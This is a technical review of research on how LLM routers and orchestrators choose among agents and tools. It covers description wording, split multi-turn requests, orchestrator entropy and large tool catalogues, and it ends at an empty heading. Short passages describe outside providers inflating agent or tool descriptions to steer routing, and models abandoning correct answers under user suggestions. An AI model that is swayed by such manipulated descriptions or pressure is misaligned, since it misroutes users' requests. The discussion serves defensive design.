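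Wording can also matter less when experiments measure success. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), removing the tools' descriptions changed the success rate of nine models by at most four percentage points on one set of tasks. But on an established benchmark whose tools relied on their descriptions, the same change lowered one model's success rate by 23 points.

Choosing correctly is harder when the router has to work out how the candidates differ. Wang paired a tool that could do the job with one that could not, and added praise to the unsuitable tool's description. When that tool covered the wrong region or language, GPT-5.4 nano and mini never chose it. When it had a numerical limit that was too low, such as a maximum file size, the praise raised nano's rate of wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%.

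Presenting the limits as separate fields and leaving out the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from removing the praise, because nano chose correctly 84% of the time when the limits were in plain sentences without praise. Wang added the split by type of limit after seeing the data. Both models are small, so the figures for a larger router could be quite different.

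At the support desk, technical faults and refund requests are easy to tell apart, so list order probably matters little. Billing and refund requests are harder to distinguish, so order may matter more. If the refunds agent can only handle payments below a certain amount, the router has to compare that limit with the customer's charge, and enthusiastic wording in an agent's description could interfere with that comparison. A program can make the comparison instead and remove the refunds agent from the list when the charge is too large.

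### Who writes the descriptions

Anyone who writes a candidate's description can influence the routing. When a desk's own developers write all the descriptions, the main danger is that they change the routing by accident. For example, a team that rewrites its agent's description to sound more capable may draw tickets away from other agents. A desk should therefore rerun its routing tests after editing a description, as it would after changing code.

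The risk is greater when outsiders supply the agents. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for connecting agents from different organisations, providers write the "agent card" that an orchestrator reads before choosing. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out that a valid signature shows where a card came from but not that its claims are true. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can only partly solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They propose giving models trustworthy records of how each tool has performed. The desk can also limit the damage by granting access to payments based on an agent's verified identity rather than its description.

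### Choices between whole agents

Few experiments have varied the descriptions of whole agents. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick a partner for a task from six agents. They told the model that all six had the same model, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and differed only in personality. In 150 trials, it chose the conscientious agent 103 times, the open-minded one 33 times and the anxious, vigilant one 14 times, and never chose the other three. The total variation distance from an even split is 0.57, out of a maximum of 0.83.

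Much of that preference depended on the task. The open-minded agent was chosen for all 30 creative tasks, and the conscientious one for nearly all the planning tasks. Whether this counts as bias is debatable, since a careful working style might well suit a planning task even when two agents are equally capable. The researchers randomised the agents' order and names with a draw seeded by the trial number, and found no sign of position bias.

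Agents can also differ in when they respond. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, assistant agents contacted agents representing restaurants or contractors and chose among their offers. The assistants tended to accept early proposals. If an orchestrator asks several agents for a plan and reads the replies as they arrive, the fastest agent may gain an advantage that shuffling the list of candidates would not remove.

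None of these experiments reorders a list of agents that overlap in responsibility and differ in quality, as the support desk's agents do. The desk can test this itself by running the same ticket through the router ten times for each of the six possible orders of its three agents. Billing comes before refunds in three of those orders. Suppose the router picks billing in 30 of the 60 runs. If it picks billing in every run where billing comes before refunds and in none of the others, the split is entirely due to position. If it picks billing in about five of the ten runs for every order, the split is random, and shuffling the list will not change it.

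## Simulations of long conversations and multi-step runs

A router's context grows during a run because every customer message and agent report is added to the history. When the router's choices then get worse or less consistent, developers often blame "long context", which can mean at least three different conditions. The table shows each one at the support desk.

| Condition | What the router reads before it chooses |
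|---|---|
| Extra text | "I was charged twice", followed by 300 lines of login records |
| Split request | "Something's wrong with my account", then "It started on Monday", then "I see two payments" |
| Leftover mistake | "I was charged twice", followed by an agent's false report that the customer has two subscriptions |

When a conversation contains extra text, irrelevant material surrounds the decisive sentence. When a request is split across messages, the router may have to choose before that sentence arrives. An earlier mistake left in the conversation makes a wrong route look reasonable. For example, if a customer is wrongly recorded as having two subscriptions, two charges seem correct. Real conversations can combine all three problems, so researchers need simulations that control what the model reads to separate their effects.

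### Splitting a request over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split about 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. The requests covered six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and API calls (commands to another program), solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. One API request is for a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. The split version opens with "Let's make a 35-min playlist" and adds the artists and their times in later messages.

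GPT-4o-mini, a small model, played the user in most of the tasks. It revealed at most one piece of the request per message, whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. For comparison, each model also received the original request and, separately, a single message listing all the pieces. Models scored 95% as well with the list as with the original, so the rewording lost little information.

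The researchers tested 15 models, with ten simulations of every request in each condition, at a temperature of 1. They scored each simulation from 0 to 100 and defined two measures for a request:

aptitude = 90th percentile of its scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude measures how well a model does in its good runs, and unreliability measures the gap between its good and bad runs. Four of the tasks are scored pass or fail. On these tasks, a request that succeeds in two to eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Unreliability on these tasks is therefore roughly the share of requests with mixed results, and it doesn't show how evenly those results split.

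Splitting the requests lowered average scores by 39%. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. The table shows five of the models and the average of all 15.

| Model | Unreliability, complete request | Unreliability, split request | API score, complete | API score, split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 50 | 98 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 47 | 95 | 63 |
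| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 51 | 97 | 48 |
| o3 | 21 | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 56 | 83 | 46 |
| Average of 15 | 24 | 50 | 90 | 51 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more reliable than Llama with complete requests but only slightly more reliable with split ones. A desk that tests its router on complete, well-written tickets could therefore choose a model whose advantage mostly disappears in live conversations.

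Some of the increase in unreliability follows from lower accuracy, because a request that a model always gets right can't have mixed results. The simulated user, like real customers, can also word its messages differently or reveal the pieces in a different order each time, so the experiment doesn't only test how consistently a model handles the same input.

Neither the amount of text nor the number of messages explains the loss. According to the 2026 version of the study, every task fitted within 20,000 tokens, and most within 8,000. In an additional test, two models translated a document about as well when the user sent it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. Each message in that test added work without changing what the model had already done, whereas each new detail in the playlist example can change the whole answer.

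In a smaller test with 31 requests, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points when the user sent a request in one message to 49 when it was split into two and 71 when it was split into eight. The researchers chose unusually complex requests for this test, so splitting a simple request in two might reduce reliability less.

### How close the tasks are to routing

Of the six tasks, the API task is the closest to choosing an agent. The average score dropped from 90 to 51, although it stayed at about 90 when the model received all the pieces as one list. However, the researchers deliberately chose requests that need several calls, and an answer scores only if it matches the full set. A model that chose the right music function but gave Maroon 5 the wrong number of minutes would fail just as if it had chosen the wrong function.

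Laban and colleagues expect performance to fall more on tasks that generate and revise content than on classification. A router that outputs one label is a classifier, so the 39-point drop may overstate how much its performance would fall. An orchestrator that writes a plan and instructions for each agent is more like the models in the study, because it may have to rewrite the plan when it receives a new detail.

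In the summarising task, the user supplied two documents per message, and the model updated its summary each time. At the eighth message, 20% of the summary's citations were to documents from that message, compared with 8% each for the second and third. A router might similarly give too little weight to the double charge if the customer mentions it in the middle of a long conversation about the app.

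### Temperature zero over several messages

Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much more for complete requests than for split ones. Laban and colleagues ran 40 requests from the four pass-or-fail tasks 20 times each on two models at different temperatures.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 | GPT-4o at 1 | GPT-4o at 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete request | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
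| All pieces in one list | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| Split request, user at temperature 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Split request, user at temperature 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

With only 40 requests, one request changing from uniform to mixed results moves the figure by about 2.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The gap between complete and split requests is much larger than that. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with complete requests and 29.7 with split ones, even though the simulated user was also at temperature zero.

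The researchers attribute this to small differences that accumulate. Numerical noise can change one token in the model's first reply, the user then answers slightly differently, and the model's next context changes as a result. The same can happen to an orchestrator whenever an agent's report depends on the wording of the instructions it received.

### Wrong answers that stay in the history

Models often answered before they had enough information. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 31 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it came in the last fifth. Early attempts could partly reflect a difficult request or a weaker model, but Laban and colleagues also found traces of old assumptions in later answers. Correct programs were 27% longer when the request was split across a conversation than when it was given all at once.

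Two versions of the simulation tested whether reminders help. In one, each new message repeated everything the user had said so far. In the other, a final message listed all the details and asked the model to try again. The table gives average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pieces in one list, new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split request | 50.4 | 59.1 |
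| Split request, repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Split request, full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating earlier messages closed about a third of the gap for GPT-4o-mini and a fifth for GPT-4o. The list at the end closed about half the gap for both models, but it is less practical because the system has to know that the customer has finished.

The final list also helps to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of missing information. It gives the model every detail in one message, as a new conversation would, but the model's earlier attempts stay in the context. GPT-4o-mini failed in 49.6% of the split conversations, and the final list corrected about a third of these failures. A new conversation should have corrected at least two-thirds, because the model failed on only 15.6% of requests when it received them as a list. For GPT-4o, the final list corrected 43%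 of failures, and a new conversation should have corrected at least 78%. The old conversation therefore caused many of the remaining failures. It contained discussion as well as wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the mistakes.

Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to summarise their requirements, then start a new conversation with that summary. A support desk's program can do this automatically because it assembles the router's context. It could summarise the customer's messages and leave out the earlier agents' guesses, as long as the summary keeps details such as the second payment. Performance rose by only about 1% when the model was warned that details might arrive gradually, according to the 2026 version.

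### Retests with newer models

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later repeated the tests with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some of the newer models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The article gives no new figure for unreliability, so the smaller average loss doesn't show that results vary less between repeated runs.

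*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) used the same benchmark with five runs per request. DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, still did badly with split requests. The paper attributes this to unclear intent and argues that high variance is not inherent to conversations. Its remedy is to rewrite the conversation as one explicit instruction, which is similar to starting again with a full list.

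Training can also reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to handle split requests, using the answers they gave when requests were complete, and concludes that this training can close most of the gap. None of these retests covers models from the second half of 2026 or measures which agent a router chooses.

### Suggestions from the user

A model can also abandon a correct choice because someone proposes an alternative. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical multiple-choice questions. A model first chose between two options. In each later message, the user proposed another option and asked the model to keep its answer or switch.

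In one version, the correct answer was among the first two options and every later suggestion was wrong. GPT-5.2 kept the correct answer to the end on 76% to 90% of questions, depending on the question set. These rates were at most 2.5 percentage points below its accuracy when it saw all the options together. Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 70% to 6% on questions based on the US medical licensing exam.

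In another version, every medical option was wrong and the right choice was "None of the Above". GPT-5.2 kept that answer to the end on only 49% to 70% of questions. Guo, Yan and colleagues report this as a drop of 21 to 35 points. However, the baselines in their abstention table are identical to the accuracy baselines for all 17 models, so the drops seem to compare abstention with accuracy, and the final rates are more informative.

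Some models accepted right and wrong suggestions almost equally often. After correctly rejecting a first wrong option, Qwen3 32B switched to about half of the later suggestions, whether they were right or wrong. GPT-5.2 accepted 89% to 93% of the right ones and 4% to 21% of the wrong ones.

At the support desk, a router might pass an unclear ticket to staff, and the customer might reply, "Couldn't the refunds agent just handle this?" The medical results suggest that a router could abandon a decision to escalate more easily than a decision to choose billing. This evidence is indirect, because the models were answering questions rather than routing requests, and the prompt explicitly invited them to switch. The results also show changes within a conversation, not differences between repeated runs.

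### An orchestrator with seven agents

Zhu and colleagues studied orchestrators directly. Their orchestrator could call seven specialised agents and worked on 679 tasks, including data analysis and report writing. The researchers built each task backwards from a known answer. Language models worked out the steps leading to that answer, wrote the tool outputs the agents would see and set a checkpoint for each step. A run ended when the orchestrator finished the task or reached 20 steps.

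They propose an equation for how the orchestrator's scheduling entropy, the spread of its probability over the agents, changes with the step number t:

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term is a wave that fades over time, the second grows ever more slowly, and the third is constant. The equation has six parameters.

| Parameter | Effect on the curve | Interpretation by Zhu and colleagues |
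|---|---|---|
| A | Size of the wave at the start | Difficulty of the task |
| γ | How fast the wave fades | How efficiently the orchestrator settles on a solution |
| ω | How fast the wave rises and falls | How often it switches between subtasks |
| φ | Where in its cycle the wave starts | Bias from the wording of the request |
| β | How much entropy grows with each step | Sensitivity to the accumulated history |
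| H₀ | Constant level | The model's own randomness |

The wave comes from an analogy with a weight on a spring, which overshoots its resting point several times before friction stops it. Zhu and colleagues reason that an orchestrator similarly swings between exploring and settling. The growing term represents noise from the growing context and comes from an analogy with diffusion, in which a substance spreads over time. Both analogies are plausible, but neither follows from how a language model works.

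The results also don't match the diffusion argument's prediction that β should be 0.5, or about 0.72 when entropy is in bits, however noisy the context is. The values fitted to six orchestrators range from 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.37 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so in practice β is a number chosen to fit the data.

### Where the probabilities come from

The equation requires the probability of each agent being called at every step. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they obtained these probabilities from the models. An appendix instead reports how often the orchestrators called each agent, across all models and tasks combined. At the first step, two agents received 98% of the calls. By the sixth, the calls were spread much more evenly, with three agents receiving 22%, 20% and 18%.

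Zhu and colleagues interpret this as growing uncertainty, but calls pooled across tasks would also spread out across agents if different tasks needed different agents by the sixth step.

### Testing the equation

The main analysis fits the equation to six steps per orchestrator. With six parameters and six points, a flexible curve can come close to almost any pattern, so a good fit is weak evidence for the theory. Zhu and colleagues report that every fit is statistically significant (p < 0.005). Even if the calculation used many runs, they still provide only six averages to determine the curve's shape.

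In a longer, more demanding test with 12 steps, the fitted curve still tracked the results, and steps with higher entropy had lower success rates (correlation −0.73). That correlation would also be expected if later steps were harder and called for a wider variety of agents.

With seven agents, scheduling entropy can't exceed log₂(7), or about 2.81 bits, but Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Max as having the highest initial entropy, at 8.42 and 7.65. These numbers are values of A, the size of the wave at time zero, before the first observed step, so they don't measure the orchestrator's initial uncertainty. By step 1, GPT-4.1's wave can contribute at most 1.84 bits, so the fitted curve may still stay within the limit over the six steps.

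The growing term has a similar problem because it has no upper limit. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it reaches 2.85 bits at step 7, already above the maximum possible with seven agents, and 4.18 bits at step 20. Once the wave has faded, only a negative H₀ could bring the total back below that maximum, but H₀ represents the model's own randomness, which can't be negative. Zhu and colleagues don't report H₀ or φ for any orchestrator, so readers can't reconstruct the curves.

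### Clean and noisy histories

In a more useful part of the study, the researchers changed the history. They replaced the agents' reports with correct information in one condition and inserted errors and other noisy signals in another. They then fitted the equation again.

| History | A | γ | β | Largest possible wave at step 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct reports | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
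| Unchanged | 3.16 | 1.56 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Added errors | 9.85 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 2.97 |

Correct reports reduced A by a factor of more than six, but the last column, which follows from A and γ, shows that the wave at step 1 is only about a third smaller than with the unchanged history. Added errors still have a large effect in that column. Both changes lowered β, which is unexpected because Zhu and colleagues say that noise amplifies the mechanisms that clean reports suppress. The baseline β of 0.47 is also puzzling, since all six individual orchestrators had values of at least 0.87 in what the paper describes as the same environment.

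This is the only experiment here that changes an agent's reports to see how an orchestrator spreads its choices. It suggests that errors in the history affect routing, but a wider spread isn't necessarily a fault. If the billing agent reports a network timeout, the orchestrator may be right to try it again or choose another agent. To show that errors make routing less consistent, the researchers would have had to repeat runs with the same faulty report and compare the routes.

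A longer history may not always widen the spread. In tests where the tasks consisted of API calls, which return short, structured results, β was 0.01. Zhu and colleagues suggest that little context builds up in such tasks. A desk could try for the same effect by having its agents report "two charges, both settled" instead of a full account history.

### How many failures come from the orchestrator

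Zhu and colleagues studied four multi-agent systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They sorted failures by hand and attributed an average of 67.7% to the orchestrator. The share ranged from 64% in a web-browsing system to 79% in one that retrieved and summarised documents. These figures include both planning and routing mistakes.

They may also overstate the orchestrator's share. When an agent fails, the orchestrator often notices and tries to work around the problem, and if the workaround fails, the failure can be attributed to the orchestrator. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the result. At the support desk, a billing agent might overlook the second charge, and the orchestrator might then call technical support and refunds without success. The last mistakes would be the orchestrator's, even though the run might have failed with better routing too.

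The paper also reports a "Consistency" score, which compares the text of a run with the text of a reference solution, using numerical representations of their meaning. The score doesn't measure repeatability, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 84% doesn't mean that it made the same choices in 84% of repeated runs. The score is also a weak indicator of success. It ranged only from 74% to 84% across the models, while the share of tasks they completed ranged from 7% to 44%.

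### Reasoning models as orchestrators

Zhu and colleagues found that heavy reasoning can harm orchestration, an effect they call the "Reasoning Trap". Switching GPT-5 from high to low reasoning raised the share of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2% and cut token use by about 69%. Qwen3-Max also did better without reasoning. The researchers propose that a model's own reasoning text draws its attention away from its instructions and the agents' reports.

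They didn't test that explanation separately from other effects of reasoning. For example, a model that reasons for longer may think of more things to check. The orchestrator was instructed not to create verification tasks without a clear sign of an error, and the extra checks would use up steps and depart from the reference solution. At a support desk, though, an extra check before a refund could be worth the delay.

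Among the models that reason before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 44% of tasks, the most of any model, but DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and GPT-5 each completed less than 12%.

Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models are generally more reliable. Their agents carried out customer-service and research tasks themselves instead of delegating them, and their measures of reliability include agreement between repeated runs. Zhu and colleagues compared steps with a reference solution and didn't measure agreement between runs. Both findings can be true, because an orchestrator can be consistent without being accurate.

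Laban and colleagues found that splitting requests made the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 about as unreliable as ordinary models. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, which may have left more assumptions in the conversation history. To determine whether reasoning makes an orchestrator less consistent, researchers would need to run the same model many times on the same contexts at different reasoning levels.

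### Evidence about routing itself

The most direct evidence is for leftover mistakes, because Zhu and colleagues altered the agents' reports and observed an orchestrator's choices. Laban and colleagues provide indirect support, because they found that a full list of details worked much better without the old conversation. Neither study measured how often an orchestrator changes its route when it receives the same mistaken history again.

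The evidence that extra text harms routing is weaker. In the orchestration study, later steps involved more text, but also different subtasks and more opportunities for error. None of these studies tested the effect directly by adding irrelevant records to a ticket without changing anything else.

The large and repeated losses from split requests were in written answers and API calls, not in the choice of an agent. Split requests also make routing harder for a reason unrelated to the model's weaknesses. If a customer has written only "Something's wrong with my account", the router doesn't have the information it needs to choose between billing and technical support. If it has to pick an agent at that point, it can only guess, though it may make the same guess every time.

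## Studies of large agent catalogues and real requests

The support desk has three agents, but a company-wide assistant may have more than a hundred, several of which do nearly the same job. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) tested how well models route requests as such a catalogue grows. It used the catalogue of a deployed office assistant, with 110 agents and 584 tools. Some agents do one thing, such as reporting the weather, while the Gmail agent has more than 15 tools. Many agents overlap, such as Gmail and Outlook for email, or Jira and Asana for tracking projects.

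The main test used 4,105 synthetic requests written by GPT-4o. Explicit requests name the tool ("send a Gmail"), and implicit ones only describe the need ("email the team about Monday's deadline"). GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each chose from catalogues ranging from 10 agents (51 tools) to all 110 agents. Every catalogue included a general assistant, a knowledge search and a web search. The models scored above 90% on explicit requests at every catalogue size, so the results below are for implicit ones.

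### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose three tools could send the email about Monday's deadline: Gmail, Outlook and a third mail program. The router picks Gmail and a calendar tool. Precision is the share of the chosen tools that are right, here 1/2. Recall is the share of the right tools that the router chose, here 1/3. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this case F1 is 0.40. If the router had picked only Gmail, precision would have been 1, recall 1/3 and F1 0.50, even though the user needs only one mail program.

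### What happens as the catalogue grows

All three models scored lower with more tools to choose from. The table gives percentages for the smallest and largest catalogues.

| Model | Precision, 51 tools | Precision, 584 | Recall, 51 | Recall, 584 | F1, 51 | F1, 584 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.5 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 34.7 | 63.7 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 42.1 |
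| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.1 | 68.6 | 61.8 | 39.4 | 66.3 | 45.9 |

As the catalogue grew, F1 fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. Recall fell by 18 to 24 points and precision by 8 to 14, so the decline came more from leaving out correct tools than from adding wrong ones. To check whether the larger catalogues had brought harder requests into the test, Gillespie and Perry tracked 731 requests whose target tool was in every version. F1 on those requests still fell, from 58.2% to 43.3%.

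However, the average number of suitable tools per request also doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2, because a larger catalogue contains more alternatives. If a router always picked exactly one tool, and that tool was always suitable, its recall would still drop from about 63% to 31% and its F1 from about 77% to 48%. Following the same 731 requests doesn't remove this effect, because those requests gain alternatives too.

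The breakdown of GPT-5.4's answers suggests that this accounts for much of the fall. Answers with exactly the right set of tools dropped from 39% to 17% of requests, and partly right answers replaced them. With all 584 tools, F1 was only 42%, but 69% of requests still received at least one right tool, which is the more useful figure for a support desk that needs one capable agent per ticket.

The fall in precision is harder to dismiss, because having more correct tools should make a wrong choice less likely. The most common error was choosing a general-purpose agent for a request meant for a specialist, which made up 19% of all choices in the full catalogue. If a support desk added a "general enquiries" agent, the router might likewise send it messages meant for billing.

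### With the right tools always on the list

A router may fail to find the right tool among hundreds, or it may find the tool but choose another. To separate these failures, Gillespie and Perry gave GPT-5.4 lists of 20 tools that always included every right one, with the rest picked at random. The model did not have to search hundreds of tools, so any remaining errors had to come from its choice among the 20.

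F1 on these lists fell from 79.0% for the smallest catalogue to 68.8% for the largest. When a real search supplied the 20 tools, F1 for the largest catalogue was 52.5%, 16 points lower. Gillespie and Perry call this 16-point difference the retrieval gap, and the ten-point drop between the smallest and largest catalogues the confusion gap. A better search could close only the retrieval gap.

The retrieval gap and the confusion gap overlap. A real search fills the list with tools that resemble the request, which are harder to reject than random ones, so part of the retrieval gap is also confusion. The growing number of right tools also affects the confusion gap, since recall on the ideal lists fell by 15 points. GPT-5.4's eight-point loss of precision, which the paper cites as evidence of real confusion, occurred with the full list. When a search supplied 20 tools, precision fell only from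 73.7% for the smallest catalogue to 72.5% for the largest.

Mix-ups between similar tools were also uncommon. About 3% of choices went to a wrong tool of the right kind, compared with 14% that went to a different kind of tool. The rate of mix-ups is probably low partly because choosing Outlook instead of Gmail usually counts as correct.

### Shortlisting by meaning

Shortlisting means cutting the candidate list to a few likely options before the router chooses. The version that worked best uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It has five steps:

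1. An embedding model converts each tool's description into numbers, which the system stores.
2. When a request arrives, the same model converts it too.
3. A program measures how similar the request is to each tool.
4. It keeps the 20 most similar tools.
5. The router reads the request and those 20 definitions, then makes its choice.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b:

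similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the two lengths. As a toy example, suppose the embedding of "I was charged twice" is (4, 3), a payment lookup tool's is (5, 2) and a password reset tool's is (1, 5). The payment tool scores 26 / (5 × 5.39), or 0.97, and the password tool scores 0.75. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

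Shortlisting raised F1 by at least about 10 points in the full catalogue, both on synthetic requests and on 1,435 real requests from the assistant's users.

| Model | Synthetic, full list | Synthetic, shortlist | Real, full list | Real, shortlist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 36.2 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 27.9 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 55.9 | 32.2 | 45.5 |

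Scores were lower on real requests, probably because they included misspellings, fragments and unclear aims. Shortlisting helped less with smaller catalogues, and with 120 tools it raised Sonnet's F1 on real requests by only 1.3 points. The gain also varied between requests. On the 731 requests tested at every catalogue size, it was only 3.1 points with the full catalogue.

Part of the shortlist's benefit comes from reducing the share of choices that wrongly went to general-purpose agents, which fell from 19% to 4%. About two percentage points of the gain came from the order of the shortlist, because the router is more likely to choose tools near the top.

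Shortlisting can also leave out every right tool, an error the router can't correct. This happened for about 9% of synthetic requests. But the router itself missed every right tool on only 10% of synthetic requests, down from 31% without shortlisting, and the share that received at least one right tool rose from 69% to 80%. With shortlisting, 60% of real requests received at least one right tool.

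The more of the catalogue a shortlist covers, the more likely it is to include a suitable tool by chance. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, compare shortlist success rates with chance. In their example of 58 tools, four of them suitable, 20 tools picked at random would include a suitable one 83% of the time. By the same calculation, a random shortlist would succeed about half the time in Gillespie and Perry's smallest catalogue and about one time in ten in the largest. The search's 91% success in the full catalogue is therefore far above chance.

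Embedding search may also help consistency because it involves no sampling, so the same request and catalogue should produce the same shortlist, apart from numerical noise. In November 2025, GitHub described a related change to its coding assistant, Copilot, in which embeddings replaced a language model for sorting tools into groups. The language model sometimes left tools out, which forced retries, while the embeddings produced reproducible groups.

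In GitHub's benchmarks, the tool that Copilot needed was already visible 94.5% of the time with embedding search, 87.5% when a language model selected the tools, and 69.0% with a fixed list. These figures do not measure how often Copilot chose that tool.

### Other ways to shorten the list

Gillespie and Perry compared several methods with GPT-5.4 on synthetic requests and all 584 tools.

| What the router receives | F1 |
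|---|---:|
| 20 tools from keyword search | 32.8 |
| Full list | 42.1 |
| Tools of the agents that a model picked first | 47.9 |
| Tools of the five agents closest in embedding | 49.1 |
| Tools from OpenAI's built-in tool search | 50.3 |
| 20 tools closest in embedding | 52.5 |
| 20 tools including all the right ones | 68.8 |

Keyword search ranks tools by the words they share with the request. It did worse than the full list at every catalogue size, which Gillespie and Perry attribute to the vocabulary that office tools have in common. It can also miss a match in meaning. For example, the message "I was charged twice" shares no words with the refunds agent's description, "returns money for confirmed billing errors".

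In two-stage routing, a model first picks agents and then chooses among their tools. The first stage picked only 1.2 agents on average, although its instructions encouraged it to include more, and its picks included a correct agent just 83% of the time. The second stage couldn't recover when the first missed.

Searching for agents by embedding also did worse than searching for tools, partly because each agent brought irrelevant tools with it. A desk whose router chooses agents could still compare the request with individual tools, then shortlist the agents that own the closest matches. Adding examples and tags to the descriptions raised F1 by 4.2 points in the full catalogue when the router chose agents, but by less than one point when it chose tools.

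Shortlisting is worthwhile only when the catalogue is fairly large. OpenAI's tool search scored about six points below the full list with ten agents, but seven to nine points above it with 30 or more. Gillespie and Perry conclude that, for their catalogue, embedding search justifies its delay of about 50 milliseconds beyond roughly 30 agents, or 180 tools. Anthropic gives a lower threshold, with accuracy starting to fall at 30 to 50 loaded tools. The support desk has only three agents, so it doesn't need a shortlist.

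### When people disagree about the right route

Three trained linguists labelled the real requests. GPT-5.4 proposed five tools for each request, and the linguists rated each tool as the best option, another valid option, or not applicable. They could also suggest other tools. A majority vote set the final labels.

The annotators' agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But for 94% of requests, they had at least one valid tool in common. They tended to agree on which tools were relevant but disagree on which of several near-equivalents was best. The 94% may slightly overstate their agreement, because all three started from the same five suggestions and people may hesitate to look beyond a list they are given.

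Several tools may be valid for one request, just as either billing or technical support can handle some messages. A test that accepts only one of them counts the other valid choices as errors. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025) therefore allows several correct agents per request and separates partly correct answers from complete misses.

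Labels based only on the text of a request can also make variation in routing look more harmless than it is, because they don't account for whether each agent has the access it needs. An annotator who reads "email the team" may accept both Gmail and Outlook, but a user with only an Outlook account can't send anything through Gmail.

### Keyword rules, a model and a hybrid

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, IBM, November 2026) shows that a router can have high overall accuracy and still fail on one kind of request. The study tested a system that helps engineers monitor software and computer networks, in which a router chooses between four agents. Of the 351 test requests, 289 were for the agent that matches data fields between products, 30 for the one that retrieves data, 29 for the one that draws charts and three for the one that deletes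 unneeded monitoring records.

The researchers compared keyword rules, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B with greedy decoding) and the system's hybrid, which tries the rules first and uses the model only if no rule matches. The model was 94.3% accurate, but a router that sent every request to the field-matching agent would have scored 82%, because that agent was the right choice for 289 of the 351 requests.

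Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four agents, so a router that always picks field matching scores poorly on it. That router has a precision of 82% and a recall of 100% for field matching, which gives an F1 of 0.90. Its F1 for the other three agents is zero, so its macro-F1 is 0.23. The model's macro-F1 was 0.83.

The keyword router's rules worked well for field matching because nearly all field-matching requests begin with "map". Most requests for data begin with phrases such as "Show me" or "Display", so the rules sent them to the chart agent or found no match. The router almost never handled data requests correctly, yet its overall accuracy was above 90%.

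The model on its own routed most data requests correctly. The hybrid skipped the model whenever a rule matched, so it scored slightly lower than the model alone on both accuracy and macro-F1. Fixed rules make the same errors every time, so repeated runs would not reveal them. Siddharth and colleagues recommend keeping rules for patterns that are almost always right, or passing a rule's result to the model as a hint.

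Macro-F1 has its own weakness here, because three requests determine a quarter of the score. Missing one of the three would lower the average by 0.05, even if the router made no other errors for that agent. The labels are also uncertain, since they came from the program that generated the requests. A person might well send some of the "Show me" requests to the chart agent, but the test has only one correct answer for each request.

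### What operators report

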